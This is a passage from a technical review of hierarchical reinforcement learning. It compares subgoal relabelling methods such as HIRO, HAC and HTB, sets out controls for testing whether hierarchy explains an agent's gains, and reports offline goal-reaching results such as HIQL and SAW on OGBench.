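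Relabelling the worker's experience with random subgoals let it learn from each step many times. With this relabelling, performance improved faster at first but plateaued early. Nachum and colleagues suspect this happened because the worker had to learn to reach almost any conceivable subgoal, when the manager needed only some of them.

HIRO's correction is still in use. *Hierarchical Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Autonomous Maze Navigation of Mobile Robots* (Hu, Zhou and Ho, 2025) applies it to a simulated robot and reports a success rate at least 56.59% higher than the baselines'. The agent also used a new exploration method and reshaped rewards, so that figure reflects the whole system, not the correction alone.

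### HAC's correction: assume a perfect worker

HAC replaces the subgoal with the state the agent actually reached. Suppose the manager's task is to get a robot to a flag. It asks for g₀, and after five steps the robot is at s₁ instead. The manager's buffer receives the following transition:

start s₀, subgoal s₁, reward −1, end s₁

This is the transition that would have resulted if the manager had set s₁ as the subgoal and a perfect worker had reached it. Levy and colleagues call this a hindsight action transition. A perfect worker doesn't change, so the label never needs another revision, and the worker's exploration noise doesn't matter either.

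In the line example, HAC stores a request of 1 whether the current worker moves 50%, 80% or 100% of the requested distance. This label is wrong for the 80% worker, because a request of 1 now produces a move of 0.8. HAC leaves such errors uncorrected on the assumption that the worker will improve, and uses subgoal testing to discourage requests that the worker can't yet meet.

The manager is trained as if the worker were perfect, but the path a perfect worker would have taken to s₁ is unknown. The manager's reward must therefore depend only on the state reached and the goal. HAC's usual reward, which is −1 until the agent reaches the goal and 0 when it does, meets this condition.

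None of these entries contains a success if the robot never reaches the flag. HAC therefore adds hindsight goal transitions, which apply hindsight experience replay at both levels. If the robot ends at s₅, the last relabelled entry is "start s₄, subgoal s₅, reward 0, goal s₅". Each level gets at least one example of success from every sequence of actions. This matters a great deal when rewards are sparse, but it doesn't correct for non-stationarity.

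In an earlier tabular test by Levy and colleagues on a row of nine squares, an agent with two subgoal levels came close to 100% success after three episodes, while a flat Q-learner needed eight. In their later work, two-level HAC beat HIRO on all three simulated robot tasks, and three levels beat two throughout. HIRO doesn't use hindsight goals, so the comparison with HIRO doesn't show which correction is better. *Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (2020) used hindsight actions, hindsight goals and subgoal testing in its own agent and found all three effective.

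Two other results favour HIRO's correction. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared relabelling methods on the U-shaped ant maze, with five runs each. HIRO's and HAC's methods both sped up learning compared with no relabelling, and HIRO's did better. Nachum and colleagues also ran a version of HIRO that replaced each subgoal with a random point near the achieved displacement, which is close to a hindsight action. Its success rate was 0% in the maze, against 99% for HIRO, and 56% on Push, against 92%. This version had no subgoal testing to penalise distant subgoals, so it isn't a fair test of HAC as a whole, but the results suggest that hindsight actions depend on HAC's other techniques.

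### What both corrections leave out

Liu and Jing (2026) object to both methods in their October preprint, *Hierarchical Time-Aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*. Their objection to HAC is that its labels record only where the worker ended up, so two workers that reach the same place after collecting rewards of 1 and 10 get the same label. This objection has little force in a maze where the only reward is at the goal, but it matters in tasks like Ant Gather, where the ant gets a reward of 1 for each apple it picks up and loses 1 for each bomb.

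Their objection to HIRO is that relabelling changes which subgoal the manager learns about. On the line, the corrected entry gives a target for a request of 1 and none for the request of 2 that the manager actually made. The estimate for 2 changes only indirectly, through the network's shared parameters. In 16 agents that Liu and Jing trained with relabelling, only 27.9% of the relabelled inputs kept the original subgoal. (These were variants of their own method, not HIRO itself.)

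The gap is smaller for subgoals that the manager still chooses. If the manager gives the new worker a subgoal of 2, the recorded actions fit that subgoal well, so the entry will often keep its label for a while. The main loss is that older experience can't help evaluate the manager's current candidate subgoals.

### Learning a subgoal's value one step at a time

Liu and Jing's alternative, HTB, relies on the fact that a primitive action has the same effect whichever worker picks it. Let t be the number of steps left before the manager chooses again. V_t(s, g) is the task return the agent can expect if the worker pursues g for those t steps and the hierarchy then carries on as usual. Q_t(s, g, a) is the same quantity with the first action fixed at a. While the episode continues, these values satisfy

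Q_t(s, g, a) = E[ r + V_{t−1}(s′, g′) ] for t > 1

Q_1(s, g, a) = E[ r + γ V_c(s′, g_new) ]

V_t(s, g) = Q_t(s, g, μ(s, g))

Here r is the task's reward, g′ is the subgoal carried forward by one step, g_new is the manager's next choice, and μ(s, g) is the current worker's action. Once the values on the right-hand side are given, any recorded step can supply the target in the first two lines, whichever subgoal the worker was pursuing. The current worker affects the calculation through those values and the third line.

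The value function needs t as an input. Suppose a subgoal gives a reward of 1 per step while it lasts and nothing afterwards. Its value is 1 with one step left and 2 with two steps left, so a function without t as an input must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases.

HTB can use the old entry on the line without relabelling it, but only to learn what happens when the agent moves 1 during a request of 2. The current worker would move 2, so the agent also needs experience of that action, or a network that generalises to it. Liu and Jing state that their result requires the data to cover the actions the current worker takes.

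HTB splits the value into two parts to help it generalise: Q_t = V_t − A_t, where V_t is shared by all actions and A_t is a correction for each action. With both policies frozen on a sparse reaching task, this split cut the average error for actions left out of training from 8.50 to 1.13. The full method also keeps A_t at zero or above, so a one-step update can't push the estimate above its current level. This limits overestimation but can block a justified increase.

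These one-step updates get only 5% of the weight in training. The other 95% goes to a longer update, which sums the recorded rewards from the current step to the end of the interval and relabels the subgoal much as HIRO does, but using only the actions from the current step on. HTB therefore partly extends HIRO's correction. It is also a larger system, with separate networks for each of the ten values of t.

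### HTB's results

The table below shows success rates on the two block tasks at 10 million steps, averaged over five runs. The first column gives HIRO's original scores from 2018.

| Task | HIRO, 2018 | HIRO, Liu and Jing's version | HTB | HTB without relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 66% | 9.6% | 32.8% | 24.4% |
| Ant Push | 92% | 0.0% | 14.0% | 0.8% |

HTB scored 23.2 points higher than the new version of HIRO on Fall, with a 95% interval from 8.8 to 39.2. On Push, the interval for the difference includes zero. HIRO's 2018 scores are for the best policy found during each run, which raises them, but HTB still reached only half of HIRO's original score on Fall. Liu and Jing note that their version of HIRO isn't an exact reproduction of the original training software. The result is evidence that HTB improves on their version, but it doesn't establish whether HTB would improve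 on a well-tuned one.

Push and Fall both pay a dense distance reward. Liu and Jing also ran four tasks with sparse rewards, eight times each, with relabelling turned off. "Long update only" is HTB's architecture without the one-step updates:

| Sparse task | HIRO | Long update only | HTB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher-v0 | 32.1% ± 32.1 | 54.3% ± 37.8 | 48.6% ± 41.8 |
| Reacher-v1 | 76.0% ± 30.3 | 95.4% ± 7.9 | 96.1% ± 3.4 |
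| Maze-v1 | not reported | 35.0% ± 39.9 | 19.4% ± 31.8 |
| MazeW-v2 | not reported | 14.8% ± 15.1 | 10.4% ± 11.4 |

The one-step updates brought no clear benefit on any of these four tasks, and the average was lower with them on three, so HTB's central idea is still unproven for sparse rewards. On Fall, by contrast, the updates raised success by about 19 points.

Relabelling can do harm, which may be the most useful finding for other designers. On the sparse version of Reacher-v1, turning it off raised HTB's success rate from 32.4% to 96.1%. Across 64 settings of HTB and its variants on the Reacher tasks, 60 did better without it. On Push and Fall, relabelling helped at some settings and hurt at others. One possible reason is that the two kinds of update move the network's weights in different directions. Liu and Jing measured the cosine between the two updates' gradients on sparse Reacher-v1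 and found 0.31 with relabelling and 0.84 without. Turning relabelling off is a simple experiment for any agent that uses it.

### Fresh data, a frozen worker or a slower one

Training the manager on-policy also avoids most of the problem, because the manager learns only from what the latest worker did. However, this takes more data. In Nachum and colleagues' comparison, SNN4HRL collected 50,000 steps, or 5,000 manager decisions, for each update of its manager. It used 40 million steps in total, including 25 million to train its skills, while HIRO used 10 million. SNN4HRL still scored close to zero on all three navigation tasks, though this may be partly because its skills were frozen. The trade-off changes when simulated experience is easy to generate, as a later section discusses.

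Freezing the worker removes the problem, because the manager then chooses from a fixed set of options. Nachum and colleagues trained a worker on random subgoals for 2 million steps, froze it and trained only the manager. This did clearly better than HIRO on Ant Gather, which they took as a sign that HIRO's correction was imperfect, but it did worse on the harder navigation tasks. Gathering apples needs much the same walking throughout, whereas Push and Fall need different movements at different stages, and a worker frozen early can't learn the later ones. Freezing is a good choice when the worker can learn every movement the task requires beforehand.

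Updating the worker more slowly is a compromise between the two, since it keeps the manager's entries valid for longer and still lets the worker adapt. HIRO instead updates the worker ten times for every manager update. In a sparse-reward task, slowing the worker from the start would be a mistake, because only the worker has anything to learn before the first success. This reasoning suggests slowing it once rewards start to arrive, but none of the experiments above tests that.

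A smaller manager buffer also reduces staleness, but it discards rare successes. Suppose one episode in 1,000 reaches the goal and every episode has 50 manager decisions. HIRO's buffer of 200,000 transitions covers 4,000 episodes and holds about four successes. A buffer of 20,000 covers 400 episodes and holds no successes about two-thirds of the time.

### When the manager's problem settles down

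*Theoretical Remarks on Feudal Hierarchies*, by Carvalho, Melo and Santos, contains the proof mentioned in the first section that Q-learning converges in feudal hierarchies. It treats the two levels as two linked MDPs. The worker's state includes the subgoal, so its MDP stays fixed however the manager behaves. The manager's transition probabilities and rewards depend on the worker's policy, so only the manager's MDP changes as the two levels learn.

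Their first theorem shows that the manager's MDP changes smoothly with the worker. They assume that a subgoal lasts a random number of steps, t, with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ. If P is the table of one-step transition probabilities under the worker's policy for some subgoal, the manager's table for that subgoal is

(1 − γ)(I − γP)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose the worker gets through a doorway with probability p at each step and then stays on the other side. With γ = 0.9, the chance that it is through when the subgoal ends is about 47% for p = 0.1, 82% for p = 0.5 and 82% again for p = 0.51. Early improvements change the manager's problem a lot and late ones hardly at all. If the worker's policy converges, so do the manager's transitions, rewards and values.

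The second theorem shows that Q-learning at the manager's level then converges too. The worker may learn by any method and at any rate, and its final policy doesn't have to be optimal, although the manager's values will then be correct only for that worker.

The proof's conditions exclude most agents in this section. The states, actions and subgoals must be finite, the agent must store its values in a table, and the manager must try every subgoal in every state infinitely often. The manager's updates use samples from the current worker, so the proof doesn't directly cover a replay buffer filled by earlier versions of the worker. The worker also needs a fixed reward. If the subgoal space drifts during training, that reward changes and the worker's policy may never settle. Carvalho and colleagues leave neural networks to future work, along with the question of which learning rates at the two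 levels would speed up convergence.

### Diagnosing the problem in a run

A manager with stale data can look much like one with a poor subgoal space or too little exploration. These checks help to tell them apart:

1. Look for task rewards in the manager's buffer. If every reward is zero, there is no difference in value for stale entries to distort, and the agent's problem is exploration.
2. Repeat the same requests. Save about 50 pairs of a state and a subgoal. At regular intervals, reset the simulator to each state, run the current worker without noise for c steps and record where it ends up. Divide the average shift between two checkpoints by the distance the worker usually covers in c steps. On the line, the endpoint for a request of 2 moves from 1 to 2, so the ratio is between 0.5 and 1. The checkpoints should be as far apart as the age of the oldest buffer entries.
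3. Sort the manager's buffer by age and compute HIRO's score for the original subgoals under the current worker. If old entries score much worse than new ones, their labels are out of date.
4. If the agent relabels, log how often the original subgoal survives and how well the winning candidate scores. A poor winning score means that none of the candidates explains the recorded actions, so the new label is wrong too.
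5. Compare the manager's value estimates at fixed inputs between checkpoints. In one sparse Reacher run, Liu and Jing found an average change of 2.67 for the original subgoals and 0.79 for the relabelled ones over the last 50,000 steps. All learning between the checkpoints contributes to this number, so a large change is a reason to look further and doesn't prove that the worker caused it.

The most direct test uses two copies of the agent, both with the worker frozen. One copy keeps the manager's old buffer, while the other starts with an empty buffer and trains only on what the frozen worker does. Both managers train until the second buffer contains a reasonable number of successes. If the copy with the new buffer does better, the old entries were hurting the manager's performance, and relabelling or a smaller buffer may help. If both copies improve on the original run by about the same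 amount, the more likely cause is the worker's continuing change, and slower worker updates are worth trying. If neither improves, the problem is probably in the subgoals or the worker itself.

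## Testing whether the hierarchy caused the gain

A hierarchical agent that beats a flat one usually differs from it in more than its hierarchy. It may replay its experience more often, discount the future less, explore in longer stretches or use information that the flat agent lacks. Two studies of agents that collect their own data tried to separate the effect of the hierarchy from the effects of these other differences.

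### Replay without options

Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that experience replay explained much of the apparent success of option discovery. Most discovery methods of the time found a subgoal and trained an option for it by replaying saved experience. Their inventors compared these methods with plain Q-learning, which used each step of experience only once.

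The test was a four-room grid with 104 cells. The agent starts in the upper-left room and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal near the lower-right corner. Three agents used plain Q-learning for 20 episodes. After that:

- One agent received four options, each leading to a doorway from anywhere else in the grid, and learned their policies by replaying its saved experience.
- Another agent received no options. It replayed its saved experience four times, which gave it the same number of updates, and used them to improve its ordinary Q-values.
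- The last agent carried on as before.

Averaged over 50 runs, the agent with options performed much better than plain Q-learning, but the agent that used only replay improved just as much. This was despite the advantage Jong and colleagues gave the options by supplying the correct doorways as subgoals.

McGovern and Barto had included a similar control. With a fixed number of updates, replay over the whole grid did worse than options, but replay restricted to states near the subgoal did as well as options. Jong and colleagues point out that such a restriction only makes sense if computation is scarce, whereas most studies measured performance against the amount of data.

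Most off-policy agents, including flat ones, now use replay, so a gain from replay is less likely to be mistaken for a gain from the hierarchy. The same mistake is still possible with any technique that only the hierarchical agent uses.

### Options in the wrong place

In a further experiment, the agent had all four doorway options, with perfect policies, from the first episode, but it learned more slowly than a Q-learning agent. As in Machado and colleagues' tests, random choices kept taking the agent back to the doorways, and the goal was at least five steps from any of them.

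Two changes made the same options useful. One agent received them only after 20 episodes, when it already had rough values for the cells near the goal. Another had them from the start but couldn't use them in the room with the goal. Both learned faster than Q-learning once they had the options, but for the second agent, the designer had to know which room contained the goal.

Replacing single moves with options also worked. An agent that used only options in the first three rooms and only single moves in the last one learned very quickly, because it had to make decisions in far fewer cells. Jong and colleagues note that this makes automatic discovery difficult. To find out that it can skip the details of three rooms, an agent would first have to explore them, which uses up the experience that skipping them was supposed to save.

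The benefit of adding options disappeared with optimistic initialisation, in which every value starts at an upper bound on the true value. The agent then tries each action until that action's estimated value falls, so it explores systematically with or without options. Even an agent with a ready-made option leading straight to the goal learned no faster than plain Q-learning, because it still had to rule out the alternatives. Added options therefore helped or hurt in this grid mainly by changing random exploration.

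### Four explanations for HIRO's success

Results from one small gridworld are weak evidence about modern agents with neural networks. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) investigated HIRO in a similar way. HIRO had learned ant tasks on which flat agents made almost no progress. They tested it on AntMaze (the U-shaped maze), AntPush, AntBlock (in which the ant pushes a small block to a target) and AntBlockMaze (in which it does this in a maze).

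Each agent trained for 10 million steps with five seeds. The flat agents used the same learning algorithm and network settings as HIRO unless the experiment required a change. The experiments tested four explanations:

1. Longer training steps: the manager learns from transitions that last several steps, so rewards spread faster.
2. Longer exploration: the agent pursues each subgoal for several steps, so it travels further than with independent random actions.
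3. Meaningful actions for training: it is easier to learn the value of "move two units right" than of a set of joint torques.
4. Meaningful actions for exploration: random changes to a target position take the ant to new places, while random torques mostly make it twitch.

### Separate intervals for acting and learning

HIRO normally uses a single subgoal interval, c, so with c = 10 the manager issues a subgoal every ten steps and learns from ten-step transitions. Nachum and colleagues split this into an exploration interval and a training interval and varied each separately. They also trained the worker as if its subgoal never changed, so that varying the exploration interval wouldn't alter what the worker was learning.

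Good results in AntMaze and AntPush required a training interval longer than one step, but increasing it further didn't consistently help. The exploration interval made no difference in AntMaze, but longer intervals tended to help on the other three tasks. Even with an exploration interval of one step, HIRO often made real progress where the flat agents had made almost none, so the length of the manager's decisions couldn't explain the whole gap.

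### A flat agent with the hierarchy's data

Nachum and colleagues trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO to separate the effects of exploration and training. The shadow agent chose joint torques directly, without subgoals. It had its own replay buffer and collected its own data, but 30% of each training batch came from HIRO's experience. The shadow agent should do about as well as HIRO if HIRO's main advantage was finding good experience, but HIRO should stay ahead if subgoals made learning itself easier.

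The shadow agent also used multi-step returns. With three steps, its learning target was

r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + γ Q(s_{t+3}, π(s_{t+3}))

where π is the agent's current policy. This carries a reward back three steps in one update, much as a manager's update covers a whole subgoal, but the agent still learns the value of a single primitive action.

The shadow agent did best with three-step returns, which made it competitive with HIRO on every task except AntMaze, where it did slightly worse. A flat agent with multi-step returns but no access to HIRO's data made almost no progress, so multi-step returns alone don't explain the shadow agent's performance.

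The paper's target, as written, discounts once every three steps instead of once per step. Some of the benefit credited to multi-step returns may therefore come from giving more weight to distant rewards, as with HIRO's manager.

### Exploring without a manager

If good data was the main advantage, a flat agent with better exploration should collect it without HIRO. Nachum and colleagues tried two exploration methods, both with three-step returns.

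Explore & Exploit uses two flat policies. One learns to maximise the task's reward, and the other learns to reach x,y goals that drift at random. At regular intervals, the agent chooses which policy to follow, picking the goal-reaching one with probability 0.2 and the reward-maximising one with probability 0.8. Both policies learn from the same replay buffer. The goal-reaching policy resembles HIRO's worker, but no manager learns to choose its goals.

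Switching Ensemble trains five flat policies on the task's reward, without any goals, and switches between them at random. Because the policies differ, each one moves the ant in a somewhat different direction.

Explore & Exploit and Switching Ensemble each did about as well as HIRO on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit fell short on AntBlockMaze, and Switching Ensemble fell short on AntPush. Keeping the same policy for several steps was almost always better than switching at every step.

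The verdicts on the four explanations were:

| Explanation | Did it matter? |
|---|---|
| Longer training steps | Yes, but only because they provide multi-step returns |
| Longer exploration | Yes, for flat agents too |
| Meaningful actions for training | No, the effect was negligible |
| Meaningful actions for exploration | Yes, for flat agents too |

Neither flat method matched HIRO on all four tasks, so a designer who can't try several exploration methods still has some reason to use HIRO. The flat methods kept one feature of the hierarchy, a separate network for each policy. Merging the networks into one made all three methods worse, and HIRO and Explore & Exploit lost the most.

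### Limits of the ant experiments

Nachum and colleagues restrict their conclusions to the designs and tasks they tried. All their hierarchies used fixed intervals, so agents that learn when to end an option could behave differently. They supplied x,y coordinates as the subgoal space, which removed the problem of finding a good one. They tested each agent on the task it had trained on, not on new ones. *On the benefits of pixel-based hierarchical policies for task generalization* (2024) reports that hierarchical policies did better than a flat one both on their training tasks and on similar new ones. The conclusions of Nachum and colleagues may therefore not hold when one agent has to learn many tasks.

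The experiments are also limited as evidence about sparse-reward tasks, because they use tasks from the group's earlier work in which the ant received a distance reward at every step. Nachum and colleagues say that sparser rewards may call for other exploration methods, such as bonuses for rarely visited states. With a reward only at the goal, the five policies in Switching Ensemble would have nothing to learn from before the first success. Explore & Exploit would still have a goal-reaching policy, so it's the more relevant control.

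### Later support for the exploration verdict

Later work has tested similar ideas on different agents. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) trained a two-level agent on NetHack. Its manager chooses how to weight five reward functions, such as rewards for eating or for revealing new parts of the map, instead of setting subgoals. The worker then pursues that mixture for up to 128 steps.

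Matthews and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from exploration and not from long-term reasoning. In runs of 8 billion steps with five seeds, changing the manager's discount had little effect, though it should matter a lot if the manager's main contribution were long-term planning. Even with a discount close to 0.99, the hierarchical agent outperformed a flat agent with a discount of 0.9995. Adding more reward functions generally improved the hierarchical agent's results.

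This is an argument by elimination, because the experiments didn't include a shadow agent trained on the hierarchy's data. The main reward is also far from sparse, since it includes reward for revealing new territory. Still, the result is consistent with the ant experiments, even though the tasks are very different.

### Two challenges

Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, separated the effect of the hierarchy from that of the designer's knowledge by comparing flat and hierarchical agents, each with and without extra rewards for useful behaviour. In one test, a G-shaped maze, the agent starts close to the goal but behind a wall. The extra rewards are for moving in each of the four directions. Only the hierarchical agent with the extra rewards made progress, succeeding about 70% of the time over ten seeds. The flat agent with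 the same rewards stayed at zero, as did the hierarchical agent without them.

The same agent did best on NetHack and on two smaller tasks, so neither the hierarchy nor the extra rewards explained the gain alone. But the flat agent received the extra rewards as a fixed weighted sum. A fixed sum can't favor moving right at first and left later, whereas a manager can produce that sequence by switching options. The gain could still come from exploration, and a closer control would have been a flat agent that switched at random between policies each trained on one of the rewards, in the style of Explore & Exploit.

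de Vries, Moerland and Plaat (2022), in *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, challenge the verdict on training more directly. They used gridworlds with a reward only at the goal, stored all values in tables and ran 200 seeds. Every agent reached the goal in its first training episode, so finding the reward wasn't the obstacle. In one comparison, a flat policy collected the data for both kinds of agent, and both could pass rewards back over the same distance. The hierarchical agents still did better.

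The gain comes from the relabelling that HAC uses. A flat Q-learner that passes rewards back over several steps has to stop at any action its current best policy wouldn't have taken. With 25% random actions and four possible moves, only about 13% of ten-step stretches contain no such action. A manager can relabel the state the agent reached as the subgoal and pass the reward back over the whole stretch in one step, whatever actions the agent took in between.

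Flat agents that passed rewards back as far as possible were still competitive with hierarchical ones, especially in small grids. Hierarchical agents also often took longer to find the goal when they collected their own data. In one open 20-by-20 grid, the first episode lasted 3,064 steps on average for a flat agent and 5,176 for a two-level one. De Vries and colleagues attribute this to the lower level quickly becoming good at reaching the random places that the untrained upper level chose.

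These results make exploration the best first explanation for a gain, but they don't rule out better credit assignment. The ant experiments may have missed such an effect because the distance reward made credit assignment easier.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

A sparse-reward study can combine the controls from these papers:

1. Build the flat baseline from the same learning algorithm as the manager, and give it multi-step returns. Try several lengths, such as 1, 3, 5 and 10 steps. If the manager discounts once per subgoal, raise the flat agent's γ to match.
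2. Give both agents the same designer knowledge, using the audit from the section on handwritten subgoals. *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (2023) gave a flat agent the same data as its hierarchical one and also trained it to predict the subgoals. The flat agent learned the simpler tasks but not the harder ones, so the shared information didn't close the gap.
3. Match the exploration. Run Explore & Exploit with the hierarchy's own subgoal space, and hold each policy for as long as the manager holds a subgoal. If the hierarchical agent has a curiosity bonus or relabelled goals, the flat agents need them too.
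4. Train a shadow agent on a share of the hierarchy's data. Where possible, also train a hierarchical agent on data from a flat one, as de Vries and colleagues did.
5. Repair the base learner first. In *When Do Options Help?*, random actions inside the options removed most of the apparent need for several options.
6. Freeze both agents before scoring them, and turn off exploration at every level.
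7. Run enough seeds to detect the difference that matters.
8. Vary c, including c = 1, and keep the intervals for acting and learning separate.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Complex 3D Environments* (Pires, Behbahani and colleagues, 2023) shows why the first and fifth steps matter. Its flat baseline used the manager's algorithm with only the necessary changes. On eight sparse-reward tasks, the flat and hierarchical agents performed about equally well. On two other tasks, both agents matched the data efficiency of earlier systems only when replayed data made up 90% of each batch instead of 50%. A study that tuned this setting for only one agent could easily have mistaken the resulting difference for an effect of hierarchy.

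Testing frozen agents, as Liu and Jing did, keeps exploration from affecting the score, but picking the best-scoring checkpoint can still inflate it. Suppose an agent's true success rate stays at 50% and 20 of its checkpoints are each tested on 50 episodes. If the tests are independent, the best checkpoint will score about 63% on average by luck alone. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of episodes and scoring it on another avoids this bias.

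Sparse-reward tasks also need more seeds, because a run often either finds the goal and learns the task or never finds it. Suppose four of five hierarchical runs succeed and two of five flat runs do. If the two agents were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about half the time, given six successes in total. With 16 of 20 against 8 of 20, it would occur about 2% of the time. The five seeds in the ant experiments were enough to show the large gap between HIRO and ordinary flat agents, but not to establish that HIRO and the improved flat methods were equal.

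A sweep over c can reveal harms as well as benefits. Pires and colleagues let options run for at most 7, 16 or 32 steps and found that 7 worked best. With a limit of 32, the agent spent about half of its first 2 billion frames on invalid goals. They also found that lowering the manager's discount made it use long options more often but reduced its return, so frequent use of options is not evidence that they help. The number of levels is also worth varying. *Hieros* (2023) reports that, in a test on Atari games, its agent did significantly better with one level than with two or more.

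### What each result would mean

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The flat agent catches up with multi-step returns or a matched discount | The gain came from the learning target or the longer horizon |
| It catches up once it has the same designer knowledge | That knowledge was enough without a hierarchy |
| Explore & Exploit catches up | Goal-directed exploration was enough, and a learned manager wasn't needed |
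| The shadow agent catches up, but no flat agent does on its own data | The hierarchy finds better data, and nobody has yet found a flat method that does the same |
| A hierarchical learner beats a flat one on the same data | The hierarchy improves credit assignment or generalisation |
| Repairing the base learner removes the gap | The hierarchy was compensating for a fault |
| c = 1 works as well as longer intervals | Long-lasting subgoals weren't the source of the gain |
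| The gap survives every control | The hierarchy itself probably helps on this task |

A shadow agent's failure is harder to interpret. Learning from subgoals may be easier, or the flat learner may learn poorly from data collected by a policy so unlike its own. Nachum and colleagues chose the 30% share by tuning, so researchers should try several shares in a new study before attributing the gain to the hierarchy.

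If computing time allows only one extra baseline, Explore & Exploit with multi-step returns is a good choice. It tests the best-supported explanation, and its goal-reaching policy can learn before the agent has found any reward.

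## Comparing hierarchical and flat agents when data is fixed or plentiful

If hierarchy helped only by improving exploration, it wouldn't help when the agent can't explore. Offline reinforcement learning provides a test, because the agent learns from a fixed dataset and doesn't act during training. If a flat agent and a hierarchical one train on the same dataset, neither can have found better data.

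The datasets in these tests contain recorded behaviour without any task reward. Any state can serve as a goal, and the agent computes its own sparse reward, typically 0 at the goal and −1 everywhere else.

### A weak signal from a distant goal

*HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) gave a reason to expect hierarchy to help even without exploration. Many offline agents first learn a value function V(s, g) and then train a policy to prefer actions that lead to higher values. When the goal is far away, good and bad actions have nearly the same value because the agent can correct a wrong step at the next one. Errors in the value estimates, however, tend to grow with distance.

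Suppose an agent on a line can move one unit left or right, and the goal is 100 units to the right. The true value of a state is minus its distance from the goal, so a step right leads to a state with value −99 and a step left to one with value −101, a difference of 2. If each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10% of its value, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of about 14. A flat policy then picks the wrong direction 44% of the time.

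A manager choosing between subgoals 10 units to either side compares values of −90 and −110. The error is still about 14, but the difference is now 20, so the manager picks the wrong side only 8% of the time. The worker then compares −9 and −11 for a subgoal 10 units away. The difference is again 2, but the error is only about 1.4, so the worker is also wrong 8% of the time. Together they choose the wrong move at most 16% of the time, using the same value function as the flat policy.

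In general, with a goal T units away and a relative error of σ, the flat policy is wrong with probability

Φ( −√2 / (σ √(T² + 1)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a subgoal k units away, the manager's error rate has T/k in place of T, and the worker's has k. The choice of k matters a lot:

| Subgoal distance k | Manager wrong | Worker wrong | Upper limit for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
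| 1 | 44% | 0% | 44% |
| 5 | 24% | 0.3% | 24% |
| 10 | 8% | 8% | 16% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 24% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 44% | 44% |

The argument's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent, as the HIQL paper acknowledges. If a smooth network overestimated both distances by 10%, the flat policy would compare −108.9 with −111.1 and still move in the right direction.

Park and colleagues therefore also measured how often trained policies chose the correct action in mazes observed as images. For goals at least 50 steps away in new mazes, HIQL was right 59.9% of the time and a flat agent 47.5%. A two-level agent whose subgoal was the next state was right 47.2% of the time, so splitting the policy didn't help unless the subgoal was further ahead. This agrees with the first row of the table.

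### How HIQL learns from recordings

HIQL learns one value function and trains both policies from it:

1. It moves V(s, g) towards r + γV(s′, g) for recorded pairs of consecutive states, and gives more weight to errors where the target is above the estimate.
2. The manager learns to output the state that the recorded agent reached k steps later, s_{t+k}. Each example has a weight of exp(β[V(s_{t+k}, g) − V(s_t, g)]), so the manager mostly imitates stretches that made progress towards the goal.
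3. The worker learns to repeat the recorded action, with a weight of exp(β[V(s_{t+1}, s_{t+k}) − V(s_t, s_{t+k})]).

In practice, the manager usually outputs a compressed version of the subgoal. Only the third step needs recorded actions, so the other two can also learn from video. HIQL scored 88.9% on one large ant-maze dataset with actions for a quarter of the trajectories, and 88.2% with actions for all of them. On a larger maze, the same reduction in actions lowered its score from 52.9% to 38.2%. A flat agent with a similar value learner and all the actions scored 50.7% and 21.6% on the same two datasets.

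The first step can credit the agent with outcomes that happened by chance. If a door opens at random one time in ten, the value function gives extra weight to the time it opened, as if the agent could have made that happen. The method is unbiased only in deterministic environments.

### Scores on OGBench

OGBench is a set of offline goal-reaching tasks from 2024, with mazes for simulated robots and objects for a robot arm to move. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, took the published scores of HIQL and five flat methods on 20 of its datasets and added their own method, SAW. SAW uses subgoals during training but produces a flat policy. The table gives success rates in percent for nine of the datasets:

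| Dataset | Flat, with HIQL's kind of value function | Best of the five flat methods | HIQL | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | 16 | 83 | 91 | 90 |
| Ant, giant maze | 0 | 16 | 65 | 73 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 0 | 3 | 12 | 35 |
| Moving point, giant maze | 0 | 68 | 46 | 68 |
| One cube | 53 | 68 | 15 | 72 |
| Two cubes | 36 | 40 | 6 | 40 |
| Scene with drawer, window and buttons | 42 | 51 | 38 | 63 |
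| Ant, giant maze, from images | 1 | 47 | 6 | 10 |
| One cube, from images | 60 | 60 | 89 | 88 |

Hierarchy clearly helps offline in the ant mazes, contrary to the prediction that it wouldn't. But HIQL did much worse than its flat counterpart at moving cubes when it observed the cubes' positions directly, so adding a manager can also hurt performance.

Some of the gap in the mazes may come from differences in network architecture. HIQL passes the state and goal through a few extra layers before they reach its value function. Zhou and Kao added similar layers to SAW and found that those in the policy network were critical for the ant and humanoid mazes. The flat agents' scores come from the original benchmark paper, so those agents probably lacked the layers. Rerunning them with the layers added would be a useful control and would take little compute.

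### Training with subgoals, acting without them

Zhou and Kao also tested whether a clearer signal was enough to explain HIQL's gains. They trained a flat policy by scoring each action on its progress towards a nearby waypoint from a manager, but gave the policy only the final goal at deployment. On the large ant maze it succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 16% for the ordinary flat policy and 90% for HIQL. The clearer signal closed about half of the gap between the ordinary flat policy and HIQL.

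Zhou and Kao think much of the rest comes from the training examples. HIQL's worker trains on subgoals that the recorded agent reached k steps later, so the recorded action was usually reasonable for that subgoal. The same action is much less likely to be good for a distant goal or for a waypoint that a manager made up. Their evidence comes from their training logs, where the recorded actions looked clearly worse for made-up waypoints, and it is weaker than the evidence from the waypoint test.

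SAW makes use of both effects. It learns V as HIQL does and trains a short-range policy, π_sub, on goals a few steps ahead. It then trains the flat policy π to maximise the average of

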